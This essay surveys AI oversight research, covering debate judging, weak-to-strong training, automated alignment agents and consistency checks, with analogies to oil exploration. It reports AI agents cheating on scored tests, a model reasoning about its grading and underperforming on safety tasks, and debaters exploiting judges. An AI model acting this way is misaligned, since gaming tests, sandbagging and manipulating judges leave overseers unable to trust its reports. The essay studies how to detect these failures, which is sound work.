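Debate improved people's answers, but the judges did not end up clearly better than chance. The percentages in the first row fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 53 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. Accuracy would also have risen from 41 per cent towards 50 if the debate had only unsettled people and made their answers more random. The consultancy group started at 51 per cent, so it could not have improved in this way. The weighted vote is more encouraging. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant and Claude Sonnet 4's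 loss was not.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a simpler format with only AI judges. One AI answers a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI decides whether the answer is right. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, because a computer can check those answers. Each judge's score was the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

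| Task | Stronger AI | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be chance. In the other three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. They also found that more rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique may be enough.

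A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can try that input. The judge can't check a criticism of an undrilled prospect this way. Elasky and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Two AIs arguing over a seismic image that the interpreter also has would lack that advantage.

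### Assisted review, weak teachers and consistency checks

An AI can also help a human reviewer without debating an opponent. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the AI alone or people without it. Other studies gave reviewers AI-written critiques of summaries and computer code. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critiques helped people find flaws, but the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, and their own answers were harder to criticise.

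Whether oversight gets harder as AI improves therefore depends on which ability grows faster. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseen AI is g points stronger and the overseer has a head start of h points because checking is easier than cheating, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − h)/400)).

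One proposal is to close a large gap in steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every extra step is another chance to fail. For an invented gap of 400 points and a head start of 400:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance each step succeeds | Chance all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
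| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Two steps work best here, but they still fail 42 per cent of the time. Engels measured performance in four games, including debate and a contest over hidden flaws in code. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, and that success rates fell in every game as the overseen AI got stronger.

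In weak-to-strong training, developers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the question as whether the strong model can exceed its supervisor. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model is right 90 per cent of the time when trained on true answers and 78 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered (78 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 60 per cent, of the gap. Like a fault-marking network trained on interpreters' labels, the strong model can overcome the weak model's random mistakes but will tend to learn the repeated ones. Calculating the share of the gap recovered also requires true answers, which developers don't have for the tasks the method is intended for.

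Consistency checks avoid that difficulty. If an AI gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and a 60 per cent chance of not happening, a supervisor can see at once that at least one forecast is too high by at least 10 points. But as with flipped seismic images, an AI can pass the check without being right.

### Ten failures that tests can measure

AI agents have already done well at safety research when a test could score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers).

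Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third got 0 overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

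For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one test did not generalise this way, so the variety of tests mattered.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse. If 150 equally good methods had scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would seem about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat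 this as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs. In most of these, the agent had cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, building training data that imitated the test, or hiding a step that broke the rules.

### Choosing the better research proposal

AI has done much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had an AI write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* then measured how often one researcher's preference matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

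| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs of proposals | 77% |

The final set included only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best AI, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60 per cent of these pairs, give or take about ten points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

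The models scored poorly partly because they favoured the proposal that best answered the question it was written for, despite instructions to ignore this. Baig and colleagues also checked consistency by swapping the order of the two proposals. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and those that changed most tended to be the least accurate. So at least in this case, a check that needed no labels gave some indication of which models matched the labels better.

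The 77 per cent measures agreement between researchers, although Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of expert accuracy. If one proposal really is better, then exactly one of two researchers who disagree is right. Two researchers who agree 77 per cent of the time therefore have an average accuracy of at most 77 + 23/2, or 88.5 per cent, and they reach that only if they are right every time they agree. If they share a mistaken assumption about how future AI will behave, their accuracy could be far lower with the same rate of agreement.

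There may not always be a right answer either. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 17 per cent of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reading fixes. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle many of those. But 21 per cent came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which no experiment would settle.

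Carrying out the proposals would be the nearest equivalent of drilling. The AI based its proposals on human-written ones for four-month projects, each with one or two researchers and 15,000 dollars of computing a month. If the 50 proposals in the final set are of similar size, doing them all would take 3 million dollars of computing and 17 to 33 years of researchers' time. That would probably cost less than the average Norwegian exploration well, which costs 36 million dollars. The results would show which projects worked, though perhaps not how much each one reduces the risk from future AI.

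METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, also found a gap between tasks a computer can check and tasks that take judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The staff's opinion is again a label, but they would have been the ones using the evaluations, and their finding none useful is a clearer result than a difference of a few points.

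### Record forecasts before the outcome

Outsiders could score the Mexican companies' forecasts because the regulator had recorded them before drilling. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution by requiring each agent to write a short paper describing its method before training a model. The system then locked the text so that the agent could not change its account after seeing the score.

Researchers often test an AI's forecasting on events that have already happened, so they don't have to wait for the results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways, and that a good score may not carry over to real forecasting. Testing an AI on a prospect has the same problem if its training data describes the discovery.

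For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six AI models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper. *IdeaTaste* interprets those ideas as weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but the ideas appear to be untested, like prospects that an AI flagged and experts rejected.

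A model's forecasts are still useful if new models inherit its biases, even though the model may be obsolete by the time the outcomes arrive. Oil companies' pessimism about the chance of a discovery lasted for decades, but we don't know how long an AI's biases last from one version to the next.

### Don't count agreement as accuracy

Labels for research judgment have the same limits as evidence that fault labels do. If 88 per cent of the TASTE labels are right, a model that agrees with 60 per cent of them could be right anywhere from 48 to 72 per cent of the time. The small sample adds further uncertainty.

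Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained models on journals' publication decisions, which are labels with real consequences. These models sorted management research pitches into four levels of quality better than human experts did, and better than eleven leading models, which barely beat chance. An editor puts more thought into a publication decision than into a quick rating, but the decision is still an opinion. A model trained on such decisions could learn which topics and styles editors prefer without learning which findings are true.

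In many areas of AI safety, we have no better standard than expert opinion for scoring a model. Low agreement with experts is still a good reason to reject a model, since one that can't match researchers even on clear-cut pairs isn't ready to choose their projects. A model that did match them could save them time, as fault-tracing software does, but its score couldn't show that its judgment was better than theirs.

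### Check where judges disagree, and a random share elsewhere

People who supervise AI can use the rule for choosing wells almost unchanged. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, two AI reviewers disagree about 500 of them, and a company can afford 300 expert checks. It might use 200 checks on the disagreements, where it is most likely to find mistakes and learn which reviewer is better. The other 100 should go to a random sample of the 9,500 answers the reviewers agree on.

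If the experts find no mistakes in that random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, both reviewers would have missed about 280 mistakes. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent, the company would need about 3,000 checks that find no mistakes.

Random checks are a poor defence against rare but disastrous answers. A company worried about a particular kind of failure, such as an agent deleting backups, should check every case where it could happen, however confident the reviewers are.

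### Ask whether the evidence could show the answer

ExxonMobil's assessors rate whether oil would be visible before they draw conclusions from not seeing it. A safety team should likewise ask how often a test would catch a bad model before it relies on a pass. If the team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that a sound model always passes, then how far a pass should lower that estimate depends on how often the test catches flawed models.

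| Share of flawed models the test catches | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

Both tests produce the same clean report, but the second hardly changes the estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Elasky and colleagues propose a similar check for debate. Before relying on debate, a developer would measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both measurements need questions with known answers, so a developer who wants to use debate on harder questions has to assume that the results carry over. They haven't tested that assumption.

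It is also hard to estimate how many flawed models a test catches, because nobody has a collection of models that became dangerous without anyone intending it. Researchers can train a flaw into a model and see whether the test finds it, much as a developer can add faint reflections to a seismic survey. But a flaw that arises by itself may be harder to find than a planted one.

### Keep reviewers independent

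Adding interpreters to a panel helps less when they all have the same training, and AI reviewers can be more alike than any group of people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises this concern. In Chen and colleagues' project, the program that approved the agents' code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. The 2.4 per cent of runs with cheating is therefore a minimum, because the monitor may have missed tricks that the agent also judged harmless.

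Carro and colleagues found a related problem when similar judges deliberated in panels. A minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Recording each judge's answer before the discussion, as the researchers did, at least preserves correct answers that judges later abandon.

However, independence may matter less when reviewers can check a claim directly. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge came from the same developer as the AI it was judging, and three of the five still showed large gains. A counterexample that breaks a program is convincing no matter who finds it. When nobody can check a claim, such as a forecast about an undrilled prospect, the only evidence is the reviewers' agreement, which is much weaker if they make the same mistakes.

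### Where the comparison fails

Unlike rock, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (2026) that the same model underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model ever underperformed on purpose, a low score would not show what it could do.

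Training can also teach a model to persuade its judge. Carro and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which training with debate improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment, debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. The oil sniffer is a closer parallel to a model that learns to persuade its judge than any drilling prospect is, because the sniffer's inventors could prepare for each demonstration. Horowitz caught them by bending the ruler without telling anyone, and safety researchers also need tests that a model can't anticipate.

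Drilling also eventually tests a seismic interpretation, even if appraisal later changes the estimated volume, whereas some claims about AI may never be tested. A company can't observe whether a model would have betrayed its users in a situation that never occurred, and researchers may take credit for preventing a harm that was never going to happen. For such claims, recording a forecast helps only if the forecaster also names an observation that would count against it.

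In other ways, AI is easier to study than rock. A developer can copy a model, give it the same task a thousand times with small changes, and restore it afterwards. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run. An oil company can't drill the same prospect twice under different conditions, so AI researchers should be able to gather far more evidence than oil companies can, at least about failures they can safely provoke.

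Researchers can't check forecasts against outcomes this way for failures that must not happen even once. Oil companies learned about their biases from thousands of wells, including many dry holes, and survived nearly all of them. If an AI failure could kill large numbers of people, nobody can wait for a few dozen examples to find out whether the forecasts were calibrated. Researchers can count smaller failures instead, such as agents that cheat on a test, but they don't yet know how well the rate of small failures predicts the chance of a catastrophic one.
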